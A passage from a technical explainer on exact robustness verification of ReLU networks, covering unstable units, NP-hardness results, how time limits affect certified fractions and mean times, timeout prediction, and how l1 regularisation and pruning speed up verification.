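| Small convolutional, LP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 698 | 1,387 |
| Large convolutional, LP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2,385 | 20,784 |
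| Two hidden layers, PGD | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2,129 | 11,625 | 103,481 |
| Small convolutional, PGD | 0 | 201 | 3,529 | 20,195 | 31,559 | 50,360 |
| One hidden layer, SDP | 39 | 17,608 | 21,689 | 27,120 | 29,770 | 29,887 |

For the first network, the hardest 1% of the 10,000 test images account for at least 97% of all the nodes explored. For the network with two hidden layers, a single image accounts for almost 12%. Even for the adversarially trained convolutional network, which has 546 unstable units, the solver needed no branching on at least half of the images. The average node count is high because about one image in ten needed more than 200 nodes and one in twenty needed more than 3,500.

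Unlike in the other rows, the upper percentiles in the last row lie close together, between about 18,000 and 30,000 nodes. The solver ran out of time on 16% of this network's images, so these figures probably show how many nodes it could explore in 1,200 seconds. The number it would have needed to finish those images is unknown.

This spread fits the simple model. Images whose relaxed minimum is already positive need no search, and among the others, an image with a moderately worse starting bound can need a search tree many times larger. So when a change to the network makes every image slightly harder to verify, most of the extra time may come from the few images that were already near the time limit.

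### Where the count fails as an explanation

The number of unstable units alone does not determine solving time. The residual network has the most unstable units in the table, 1,906, but takes 15 seconds, while the network with one hidden layer has 298 and takes 312 seconds. Part of this gap may arise because the residual network misclassifies 72.93% of the test images even without perturbation, so the solver has nothing to search for on those images.

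It is fairer to compare the network with one hidden layer with the large convolutional network at ε = 0.1. Both misclassify fewer than 5% of MNIST images, and they have almost the same number of unstable units (298 and 312). The solver explored an average of 4,641 nodes per image for the first network and 8 for the second.

Xiao and colleagues give further evidence from the same verifier, with a 120-second time limit. They report solve time separately from build time, so their figures better reflect the time spent on the search. They trained and verified three MNIST networks of one architecture at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. As ε rose, the average number of unstable units fell from 278 to 198 to 161, but the mean solve time rose from 6.43 to 9.41 to 11.80 seconds, and the share of timeouts doubled from 2.9% to 5.8%.

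Xiao and colleagues also trained versions of these networks to have fewer unstable units. Two of them had nearly identical counts, 101.0 at ε = 0.1 and 101.5 at ε = 0.3, but their mean solve times were 0.49 and 2.78 seconds. A CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 had only 54.2 unstable units, yet its mean solve time was 22.33 seconds. Timeouts account for only 3 seconds of that mean, since about 2.5% of the images reached the limit.

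Xiao and colleagues found that solve time depended mainly on the number of 0/1 variables and the total number of variables, which is smaller when many weights are zero. Some programs with few 0/1 variables still took a long time, and they leave open which other properties make a program hard.

### Labels, relaxations and margins

In the simple model, anything that lowers the relaxed minimum can enlarge the search. One possible cause is therefore the number of wrong classes left to rule out, because each gives the relaxation another way to reach a negative margin. In the network with one hidden layer, all nine wrong classes were left.

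But the number of labels eliminated partly reflects how tight the bounds on the scores are. If the verifier can eliminate none, the bounds are wide compared with the differences between the scores, and wide bounds would probably make the search long anyway.

Another possible explanation is the tightness of the relaxation. A unit with bounds of −0.01 and 5 and a unit with bounds of −5 and 5 are both unstable, so each adds one to the count. At z = 0, where ReLU outputs 0, the triangle relaxation allows an output of up to about 0.01 for the first unit and 2.5 for the second, so the first hardly affects the relaxed minimum. The effect of a unit's error also depends on the weights that carry its output to the scores.

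Experiments that change only the bounds provide more direct evidence, because the network stays the same. In the ablation, the search grew by a factor of several hundred when the bounds had to hold for every valid image. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead tightened the bounds inside the network during the search, which reduced the number of cases by 96% in some instances. Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of the triangles' height, because tighter bounds also make some unstable units stable.

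The true margin should matter too. A crude relaxation can prove that the correct class wins if its margin is wide everywhere in the perturbation set, but if it barely wins, the solver must remove nearly all of the relaxation's error wherever the margin is small. A larger ε makes both problems worse, because it widens the bounds and can only lower the minimum margin. This may be why Xiao and colleagues' solve times rose with ε while the counts fell. Their tables do not include margins, so this is an inference.

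### Just above the training ε

The number of unstable units also depends on how the ε used in verification compares with the ε used in training. Tjeng and colleagues took three MNIST networks trained to be robust at ε = 0.1 and counted the units that the verifier could not prove stable as they varied ε. The count rose with ε in all three, but only the small convolutional network trained on an LP bound showed a sharp rise, which began as soon as ε passed 0.102.

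Tjeng and colleagues attribute the units' stability to robust training, which requires the network's output to change little around each training image but still vary enough elsewhere to tell the digits apart. Stable units allow both, because a unit can be stably on for one image and stably off for another. Training on a bound computed for ε = 0.1 does not penalise units for being unstable at ε = 0.11.

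Because of this jump, verification time measured at the training ε may poorly predict the time at a slightly larger ε. Two networks with similar numbers of unstable units at 0.1 could have very different numbers at 0.12, so comparisons of how easy they are to verify should state both values of ε.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed input in polynomial time by running the network on it. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, so a verifier that replaced the exponential growth with polynomial growth on every network would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

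The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

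Each clause's y value is 0 if all three of its parts are false and 1 if at least one is true. The network adds the y values of all n clauses, and an input satisfies the property if the sum equals n. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

The proof must also rule out fractional inputs, but the published version does this incorrectly. To force x close to 0 or 1, it requires max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and δ, where δ is a small number. However, the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the requirement allows that value. The property can instead require max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x) to equal 1, which for x between 0 and 1 is true only at x = 0 and x = 1.

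Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on every network and every property. The theorem does not show how common hard cases are, or that a verifier must examine anything close to 2ᵁ patterns. The networks in its proof encode logic puzzles, and training on images may never produce networks like them. Katz and colleagues note that solvers for NP-complete problems often perform reasonably well in practice.

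The theorem also does not rule out polynomial-time verification for networks with few unstable units. In the construction above, the pre-activation 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ranges from −2 to 1 if the clause has three different variables, so every such clause adds an unstable unit and U grows with the formula. If U stays below some fixed number, 2ᵁ is bounded by a constant and the total time is polynomial in the size of the network. This is a theoretical reason to make units stable, although the constant is far too large to be useful when U is 121.

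A branch-and-bound proof of robustness consists of the whole search tree, whereas a single counterexample is enough to disprove robustness. Computer scientists generally doubt that every true robustness claim has a short proof.

### Networks with few inputs

An image classifier has hundreds of inputs, but a controller may have only five, and with few inputs many on/off patterns cannot occur. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, for example, although three units allow eight patterns. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a method that lists the regions and solves a linear program on each. For d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units, the running time is about

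nʰᵈ × (a polynomial in the size of the problem)

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so nʰᵈ is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Even the smaller number is far too many cases to check one by one. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs, nʰᵈ is far larger than 2ᵁ, so it is not a useful bound.

For a fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs d, the time is polynomial in n, but the power of n grows with d. Froese and colleagues prove that, for networks of any fixed depth with at least one hidden layer, this power must grow in proportion to d if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is a standard assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

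Froese and colleagues start from a graph in which each node has one of k colours, and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. They build a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, one per colour. Its largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. If verification were much faster for networks with few inputs, it could therefore detect such a group faster than the hypothesis allows.

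Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Even for a network with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited.

### Does noise on the weights help?

All of these constructions use very precisely chosen weights, so a little random noise on the weights might make the hard cases easy. A trained network would then be unlikely to contain a hard case by accident. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programs, which can take exponential time on specially built problems but takes polynomial time on average once noise is added to them. Smoothed analysis studies this average over the noise for the worst possible starting problem.

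In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) argues that adding noise to a network's parameters does not make verification tractable. An adversary chooses a network, then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise, is clipped to between −2 and 2, and is rounded to a fine grid. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, no exact verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial in the size of the network, the precision of its numbers and the inverse of the noise level for every network the adversary might choose. This already holds for networks with one hidden layer and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

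The proof again encodes a 3-SAT formula, now with four units per clause. Three of them add ⅓ for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts ⅓ for every true literal after the first, so a clause contributes ⅓ to the output if it is true and 0 if it is false. Soltanalian shows that fractional inputs cannot do better than the best choice of 0s and 1s, so if a formula with m clauses has a solution, the network's largest output is m/3.

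The two answers must be far apart to withstand noise. By a known theorem, it is NP-hard even to tell formulas with a solution from those in which every choice leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For formulas of the second kind, the largest output is at most m/3 − m/30, so a threshold halfway between that value and m/3 leaves a gap of m/60 on either side. The noise affects up to 14m + 4 numbers, and its total effect on the output also grows in proportion to m. At the chosen noise level, Soltanalian's bound on the average effect is about 0.009m, which is smaller than the gap of about 0.017m. The chance that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem quickly with high probability.

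In Soltanalian's tests on 18 random formulas, his expression for the largest output matched a mixed-integer solver's results up to rounding error. These tests check only the encoding and leave the claim about running time untested. The work is a single-author technical report, and he states that he used large language models substantially to explore the proof and draft the text. The theorem is best treated as provisional until other specialists have checked it.

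Even if Soltanalian's theorem is correct, its starting networks are the worst an adversary can find, and nearly all of their units are unstable over the input box. By contrast, about 2.5% of the units are unstable in the small convolutional network trained on an LP bound at ε = 0.1. Soltanalian says the theorem does not predict running times for trained networks or rule out polynomial-time verification when training creates large margins or when the number of unstable units is bounded.

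## How does the time limit change the certified fraction?

A few inputs take far longer to verify than the rest, so almost any practical time limit leaves some of them undecided. These undecided inputs count as failures in the certified fraction, although some or all of them may be robust.

### Bounds on the true accuracy

With a limit of T seconds per input, the three possible outcomes divide the test set into shares that add up to 1:

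C(T) = share proved robust within T seconds

E(T) = share that the network misclassifies, or for which the verifier finds a counterexample within T seconds

U(T) = share still undecided after T seconds

C(T) is the certified fraction. The undecided inputs could all be robust or all have counterexamples, so

C(T) ≤ true adversarial accuracy ≤ 1 − E(T)

The gap between the two bounds is U(T), the share of timeouts. Many papers report the same bounds as errors, with E(T) as the lower bound on the adversarial error and 1 − C(T) as the upper bound.

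If a longer limit only lets the same search continue, C(T) and E(T) never decrease, so the bounds on the true adversarial accuracy can only tighten.

A higher certified fraction does not always mean a more robust network. At ε = 0.1, the adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has an adversarial accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. The network of the same architecture trained on an LP bound has an adversarial accuracy of exactly 95.62%. The second network has the higher certified fraction, but the first could be slightly more robust.

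The time limit often covers only part of the verification. Tjeng and colleagues' limit of 1,200 seconds and Xiao and colleagues' limit of 120 seconds both apply only to the solve stage. For one of Xiao and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 networks, the build stage took an average of 402 seconds per image, more than three times the limit.

### What a longer limit costs

Papers usually report the capped mean time, which counts each timeout as exactly T seconds. Raising the limit by one second adds nothing for the inputs already decided and up to one second for each of the others. The capped mean time therefore grows at a rate equal to the undecided share:

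d(capped mean time)/dT = U(T)

For example, suppose that six of ten images need 1 second each, two need 50 seconds each, one needs 600 seconds and one needs 10,000 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, the verifier leaves two images undecided and the capped mean is 30.6 seconds. With a limit of 1,200 seconds, it decides one more image and the capped mean rises to 190.6 seconds. Between 100 and 600 seconds, each second added to the limit raises the mean by 0.2 seconds because two images are still running. Between 600 and 10,000 seconds, only one image is still running, so each added second raises the mean by 0.1 seconds without deciding another image.

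Raising the time limit adds the most verification time on networks where the verifier leaves the most inputs undecided, and none where it already decides every input. Xiao and colleagues gave the verifier an hour per image on an adversarially trained MNIST network with no further regularisation, and it left 77 of 100 images undecided. Each further second would therefore have added about 0.77 seconds to the mean time per image.

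On a single network, each extra second of the time limit adds less to the mean verification time as inputs finish, but the number of inputs finishing per second can fall much faster. If every tenfold increase in the limit halved the share of undecided inputs, that share might fall from 16% at 10 seconds to 8% at 100 seconds and 4% at 1,000 seconds. With a smooth decline in between, the first increase would add about 9 seconds to the mean time and the second about 46. Each additional percentage point of inputs decided would therefore add about 1.1 seconds to the mean time in the first increase and 11 in the second.

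Capped mean verification times measured with different limits are not comparable, and changing the limit can reverse a ranking. If a verifier takes 1 second on 90% of one network's inputs and never finishes the rest, the capped mean is 10.9 seconds with a 100-second limit and 100.9 seconds with a 1,000-second limit. If it takes 20 seconds on every input of a second network, that mean is 20 seconds with either limit. The second network therefore looks slower to verify than the first with the 100-second limit, but faster with the 1,000-second limit.

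### How much of the mean comes from timeouts

Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network with one hidden layer shows how much timeouts can matter. With a limit of 1,200 seconds, its adversarial error lies between 14.36% and 30.81%, so the verifier timed out on 16.45% of the images. If the mean covers all 10,000 test images and counts each timeout as 1,200 seconds, the timeouts contribute

0.1645 × 1,200 ≈ 197 seconds

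to the mean of 312 seconds. The remaining 115 seconds come from the decided images, which took about 138 seconds each. Doubling the limit could add up to another 197 seconds to the mean, and it would add that much only if none of the undecided images finished.

The same calculation gives very different proportions for three other MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. All three use the small convolutional architecture and were trained adversarially. Two of them were also trained with ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

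| Network | Limit (s) | Timeouts | Mean time (s) | Part from timeouts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer (Tjeng and colleagues) | 1,200 | 16.45% | 312 | 197 |
| Convolutional, ℓ1 (Tjeng and colleagues) | 1,200 | 3.00% | 136 | 36 |
| Convolutional, ℓ1 (Xiao and colleagues) | 120 | 13.81% | 22 | 17 |
| Convolutional, no ℓ1 (Xiao and colleagues) | 3,600 | 77% | 2,970 | 2,772 |

Tjeng and colleagues' times include the build stage, and Xiao and colleagues' do not.

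The contribution of timeouts to mean solve time depends on which inputs the mean covers, especially if the network misclassifies many of them. One of Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks misclassifies about half of the unperturbed test images, and the verifier timed out on 26.37% of the test set. Timeouts contribute 32 of the 83 seconds of mean solve time if the mean covers all test images, but 62 seconds if it covers only the correctly classified ones.

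A second verifier, like more time, can decide some of the remaining inputs. For the network with one hidden layer, adding the 372 images that only an earlier incomplete verifier certified raises the certified fraction from 69.19% to 72.91%. The incomplete verifier alone certified 65.23%.

### A slower solver acts like a shorter limit

If one solver takes k times as long as another on every input, giving it T seconds is equivalent to giving the faster one T/k seconds. Using a slower processor is likewise equivalent to shortening the time limit. In practice, the difference in speed varies between inputs because solvers search differently, but a slower solver still gives wider bounds.

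Tjeng and colleagues tested this on the convolutional network trained on an LP bound, at ε = 0.1. They compared Gurobi with two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK.

| Solver | Lower bound on error | Upper bound on error | Undecided | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 4.38% | 0% | 3.52 |
| Cbc | 4.30% | 4.82% | 0.52% | 18.92 |
| GLPK | 3.50% | 7.30% | 3.80% | 35.78 |

The network and its true error are the same in every row, so a reader who saw only the certified fractions could mistake a difference between solvers for a difference in robustness. With GLPK, the exact verifier did worse than methods that need much less computation. A PGD attack had already shown that the error was at least 4.11%, and an incomplete verifier had shown that it was at most 5.82%.

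GLPK's reported mean time of 35.78 seconds is too low for its share of timeouts. If each timeout counted as 1,200 seconds, the timeouts alone would add about 46 seconds to the mean. Either the limit was shorter in this test or the mean leaves out some timeouts. The figures for Tjeng and colleagues' other networks do not have this inconsistency.

Gurobi decided every image, including the 380 that GLPK left undecided. Of those 380, 88 (23%) were not robust, compared with 3.6% of the images GLPK decided. Undecided inputs may therefore differ from decided ones, and assuming otherwise would have put this network's error at 3.6% instead of 4.38%.

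One likely reason is that an input with a margin close to zero is hard to decide and more likely to have a counterexample. Cbc's results show a similar pattern, with 8 of its 52 undecided images not robust, but both comparisons come from a single network.

### The same verifier with two limits

Xiao et al. and Tjeng et al. each verified a small convolutional MNIST network trained with adversarial training and ℓ1 regularisation. The verifier timed out on 13.8% of images with a limit of 120 seconds and on 3.0% with a limit of 1,200 seconds. If the two networks were equally hard to verify, the verifier would have decided nearly four-fifths of the images that timed out at 120 seconds when given the longer limit.

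This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks come from separate training runs with different ℓ1 settings, and Xiao and colleagues used a later version of the verifier. However, the networks have similar numbers of unstable units (505 and 546), and both groups used the same version of Gurobi on similar processors.

A better test runs one verifier on the same inputs with two time limits. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They tested eight exact verifiers on 79 networks, with 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per image. Three of the verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs), which cost more to rent than ordinary processors. To compare verifiers at equal cost, they also reported results for these three with a limit of about 77 seconds, which is one hour divided by 46.9.

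The table shows how many inputs each verifier decided on ReLU networks without max-pooling, out of 2,500 for each dataset, at ε = 0.012.

| Verifier | MNIST, 77 s | MNIST, 3,600 s | CIFAR-10, 77 s | CIFAR-10, 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,245 | 2,247 | 1,819 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,083 | 2,103 | 1,622 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,171 | 1,188 | 2,217 | 2,332 |

Making the time limit 47 times as long barely changed how many inputs the verifiers decided. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where BaDNB decided 115 more inputs, or 4.6 percentage points. The MNIST columns are a better guide to the certified fraction, because 2,180 of the 2,308 MNIST inputs decided by at least one of these verifiers were robust. On CIFAR-10, 2,262 of the 2,364 such inputs were not robust, so those columns mostly count counterexamples.

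The extra time helped so little partly because many failures were not timeouts. On the MNIST networks, β-CROWN left 253 inputs undecided, at most two of them because of timeouts. Nearly all the others ended in errors, which a longer limit would not have fixed. In such a study, the gap between the bounds is larger than the share of timeouts. Another verifier, nnenum, often exceeded its 3 GB memory limit, but when König and colleagues gave it more memory, it mostly timed out instead.

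These errors also distort the average times. König and colleagues report an average of 96 seconds for β-CROWN on MNIST, over the 2,308 inputs that at least one GPU verifier decided. β-CROWN failed on 61 of these, and counting each failure as 3,600 seconds adds 95 seconds to the average. The inputs it decided took about a second each. At least 59 of the 61 failures were not timeouts, so most of the reported average is a penalty rather than running time. With a limit of 600 seconds, the same runs would have averaged about 17 seconds.

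König and colleagues also plotted how the share of inputs decided grew with running time. On MNIST, MN-BaB decided more inputs than β-CROWN at short times, but β-CROWN decided more in the end. The table shows that β-CROWN was already ahead at 77 seconds, so MN-BaB would rank higher only with a shorter limit.

Splitting the time between two verifiers can also decide more inputs than giving it all to one. On the MNIST networks, VeriNet decided 1,799 inputs with an hour per input, and nnenum decided 1,754. Running both for half an hour each would have decided 1,817. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet decided 841 and Neurify 915, and splitting the hour between them would have decided 963.

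### Where the computing time goes

In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) recorded the inputs solved and the total computing time for three branch-and-bound verifiers, αβ-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval. They ran the verifiers on 11 benchmarks, each consisting of one network and 500 to 980 inputs. Some verifiers did not support every network, which left 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark.

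Every run had a limit of 600 seconds, and the recorded total times are consistent with this limit. On the Marabou benchmark, for example, αβ-CROWN left 307 of 500 inputs unsolved. At 600 seconds each, these would take 51.2 GPU hours, close to the recorded total of 51.7.

Across all 27 combinations, the verifiers failed to solve 6,006 of 19,354 inputs. At 600 seconds each, the failures took about 1,001 of the 1,072 GPU hours. So 31% of the runs used 93% of the computing time without deciding anything, while the successful runs took about 19 seconds each. (In one combination, the unsolved inputs would have taken slightly longer than the recorded total, so a few runs must have ended early. This hardly affects the result.)

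### Predicting timeouts

Kaulen and colleagues tried to save this time by predicting which runs would fail. Their method pauses the verifier every 10 seconds and passes measurements to a classifier trained on earlier runs, which estimates how likely the run is to reach 600 seconds without an answer. If this estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the method stops the run and records the input as undecided. Otherwise the verifier continues until the next checkpoint.

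Some of the measurements describe the problem before the search begins:

- the gap between the two highest scores on the unperturbed input
- the bounds that a quick incomplete method finds
- the margin at the best point an attack found
- the number of unstable units

Others track the search, including the number of nodes created and processed, the share of nodes already settled, the current bounds and the depth of the search tree. For verifiers that process nodes in batches on a GPU, the method also uses the number of batches so far and how long the last one took.

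Each checkpoint has its own classifier, a random forest that combines the predictions of 200 decision trees. Kaulen and colleagues trained the classifiers separately for each verifier and benchmark. They split the inputs into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. For the test, they used recorded verifier runs to work out when the method would have stopped each run, rather than running the verifiers again.

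With a confidence threshold of 0.99, the classifiers identified 84% of timeouts on average. They wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that lasted past the first checkpoint and would have succeeded. Running time fell by an average of 64%, with all 27 combinations weighted equally even though some took far longer than others. Total computing time fell by 77%. The next table adds up the results for all 27 combinations at the three thresholds that Kaulen and colleagues report in detail.

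| Confidence threshold | GPU hours | Share of full time | Solved inputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 1,072 | 100% | 0 of 13,348 |
| 0.99 | 242 | 23% | 41 (0.3%) |
| 0.9 | 125 | 12% | 120 (0.9%) |
| 0.5 | 67 | 6% | 506 (3.8%) |

The method records a stopped run as undecided, so a wrong prediction can only widen the gap between the bounds, not produce a false proof of robustness.

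The 41 inputs lost at 0.99 were unevenly distributed, with ten coming from αβ-CROWN on a small convolutional MNIST network. Without early stopping, the verifier had solved 979 of the 980 inputs there, so the classifiers had almost no timeouts to learn from and early stopping could save little time.

The 64% saving also leaves out the time needed to produce the training data. Each classifier learned from four-fifths of a benchmark's inputs, and the verifier had to run on all of these with the full time limit. Someone verifying a new network once would have to do such runs before saving any time. The saving would be larger in practice if far fewer training runs were enough, or if a classifier trained on one network worked on another.

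A short fixed limit is a simpler alternative. On the Marabou benchmark, only 11 to 15 of the inputs each verifier solved took longer than 10 seconds. αβ-CROWN solved 193 inputs in total, so a 10-second limit would have kept at least 178 of them and taken at most 1.4 GPU hours instead of 51.7. Early stopping at 0.99 took 2.5 hours and kept 192. Most of the time saving on this benchmark therefore did not require prediction, and the classifiers mainly helped to keep the inputs that took longer to solve. They should help more on benchmarks with more of these inputs.

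### What predicts a timeout

Measurements of the search tree, especially the number of nodes, were the most useful overall. Bounds computed before the search mattered mainly at the early checkpoints. The number of unstable units had little influence for αβ-CROWN and VeriNet. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of unstable units limits the depth of the complete search tree, which the verifiers could not fully explore within 600 seconds.

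Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the actual running time from the first 10 seconds of a run. For αβ-CROWN on two fully connected MNIST networks, the predicted and true times had rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The predictions were poor on several other benchmarks, and they conclude that the predictions do not generalise well enough for practical use.

On those two fully connected networks, αβ-CROWN spent the first 40% of its time budget, or 240 seconds, tightening its results with mixed-integer programming. If it kept this proportion, a 1,200-second limit would double that stage to 480 seconds. The first 600 seconds of the longer run would then differ from a complete 600-second run, and the verifier might take longer on some inputs that it solved under the shorter limit.

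## How does making the weights sparse change time and certified fraction?

For a given network, a longer time limit lets the verifier decide a few more inputs. Whoever trains the network can often gain more by changing it so that fewer inputs reach the limit. The simplest change is to make many of its weights zero.

Xiao and colleagues combined three methods. The first, ℓ1 regularisation, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

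error on the training data + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

In plain gradient descent, this penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same small amount at each step. The more common ℓ2 penalty, on squared weights, pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave weights small but not negligible. Xiao and colleagues set λ to 0.00002 on MNIST, the highest value they found that did not hurt test accuracy.

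Gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so ℓ1 regularisation leaves many tiny weights in the verifier's program. Small-weight pruning sets these to zero. Xiao and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.001.

ReLU pruning works on units instead of weights. If a unit is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, Xiao and colleagues replace its output with zero. If it is off for fewer than 10%, they replace its output with z, its pre-activation. Either way, the unit becomes linear for every input and never needs a 0/1 variable. Pruning slightly changes the function the network computes, so the verifier has to check the pruned network.

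### What a zero weight saves

The program represents each pre-activation as an equation with one term per non-zero weight. A convolutional layer reuses each weight at many positions, so one weight in the first layer of the small convolutional MNIST network can appear in up to 196 equations. The verifier solves linear programs to compute bounds, and the solver runs more of them during the search, so shorter equations can save time in both stages. A whole unit drops out of the program only when all the weights into it or all the weights out of it are zero.

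Zero weights also narrow the bounds from interval arithmetic. Subtracting the formula for the lower bound from the formula for the upper bound gives the width of a pre-activation's interval:

u − l = |w₁|(u₁ − l₁) + … + |wₙ|(uₙ − lₙ)

Setting a weight to zero removes a nonnegative term from the width of the neuron's pre-activation interval. Taking max(z, 0) never widens an interval, so the bounds in later layers stay the same or get narrower. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* proves this for any choice of zeroed weights, as long as the other weights stay fixed. Retraining after pruning could widen the bounds again, although they stayed narrower in the paper's experiments.

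Tiny weights can matter because interval arithmetic adds up the worst case for every weight. If a unit has 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.0005, each on an input whose interval has width 0.2, together they add 0.1 to the width of the pre-activation interval, although their effects would mostly cancel in the real network.

Removing a weight can make a stable unit unstable, even though it narrows the unit's interval. Take z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Then z lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the unit is always on. Without the x₂ term, z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which is half as wide but includes zero. Removing a tiny weight barely shifts z, so this is mainly a risk of heavy pruning.

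Solvers work with rounded numbers, so a program whose coefficients range from very small to very large is more prone to rounding trouble. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that removing the smallest weights also helps by narrowing this range, but they did not measure this effect separately from the effect of a smaller program.

### Adversarial training already acts on the weights

Adversarial training makes weights somewhat sparse without any explicit penalty. The reason is easiest to see in a network with no ReLU units and two classes, whose margin is a linear function:

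margin(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An attacker who may move each coordinate by up to ε does the most damage by moving every one of them by the full ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the lowest margin is therefore

margin(x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and an attacker can move each input coordinate independently by up to ε = 0.1. The attacker can then lower the margin by up to 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. To keep the worst-case margin high, training has to keep the sum of absolute weights low, and ℓ1 regularisation penalises this sum.

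Xiao and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call adversarial training and ℓ1 regularisation equivalent. In adversarial training, the sum of absolute weights is inside the error term. Once the network classifies an image correctly with a wide worst-case margin, the error is nearly flat, so training does little to shrink the weights further. An explicit ℓ1 penalty continues to shrink them, which may be one reason why adding it to adversarial training still helps.

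The derivation does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, where the evidence is empirical. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often had many sparse layers, but this sparsity was not enough to make them easy to verify.

### Four steps on one architecture

Xiao and colleagues added the three methods one at a time to adversarial training, using the small convolutional MNIST architecture with 4,804 units and ε = 0.1. The numbers of unstable units and the times are means per image.

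| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable units | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Certified fraction | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only* | 99.17% | 1,517.9 | 650.93 | 2,970.43 | 19.00% | 77.00% |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 505.3 | 79.13 | 21.99 | 82.17% | 13.81% |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 502.7 | 19.30 | 11.71 | 89.13% | 5.80% |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 278.2 | 9.61 | 6.43 | 91.58% | 2.87% |

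*Limit of 3,600 seconds on the first 100 test images. The other rows used a limit of 120 seconds on all 10,000.

The certified fraction rose from 19.00% to 91.58%, while test accuracy fell by 0.23 percentage points. The increase probably came from the verifier proving more of the robust images robust within the time limit, rather than from the networks becoming more robust. Accuracy under a PGD attack stayed between 95.04% and 95.38%, and the verifier's upper bound on true adversarial accuracy fell slightly, from 96.00% to 94.45%.

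The mean solve time in the first row is 135 times that in the second, but the two means were measured under different time limits, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of ℓ1 regularisation. With a limit of 120 seconds, the first network's mean would have been at most 120 seconds. It would have been at least 92 seconds, because the 77 images that ran for an hour would have contributed that much, assuming the mean covers all 100 images. That range is about four to five and a half times the second network's mean of 22 seconds.

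For the certified fraction, the difference in limits instead makes the table understate the gain from ℓ1 regularisation. The verifier had 30 times as long per image on the first network and still certified only 19%. With 120 seconds it would have certified no more than that of the same images. The sample is only 100 images, but sampling error could not plausibly account for a gap of 63 points.

These capped means don't show how much ℓ1 regularisation would speed up the search if it ran to completion, because the full search times for the 77 unfinished images are unknown. The time limit does not cover the build stage, which took about eight times as long without ℓ1 regularisation.

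An adversarially trained network from Tjeng and colleagues, with the same architecture and also an ℓ1 penalty, supports the same conclusion. Only 3% of images timed out, and this time the regularised network had the shorter time limit, a third of the unregularised network's. The two training runs differed in other ways too, but a longer time limit cannot explain the regularised network's advantage.

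### What each step changed

ℓ1 regularisation removed two-thirds of the unstable units, which fell from 32% of all units to 11%. The formula for interval widths suggests why, since smaller absolute weights narrow the bounds and fewer intervals then include zero. Having fewer unstable units shortens both stages. The penalty presumably made each linear program smaller as well, but Xiao and colleagues do not report the share of zero weights in any of the four networks, so the two effects cannot be separated for this step.

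Pruning small weights left the number of unstable units almost unchanged, at 503 instead of 505, but build time fell from 79 to 19 seconds and mean solve time from 22 to 12 seconds. The number of 0/1 variables cannot explain this speedup. The most likely cause is linear programs that take less computation to solve, perhaps together with better numerical conditioning and slightly tighter bounds on the units that remained unstable.

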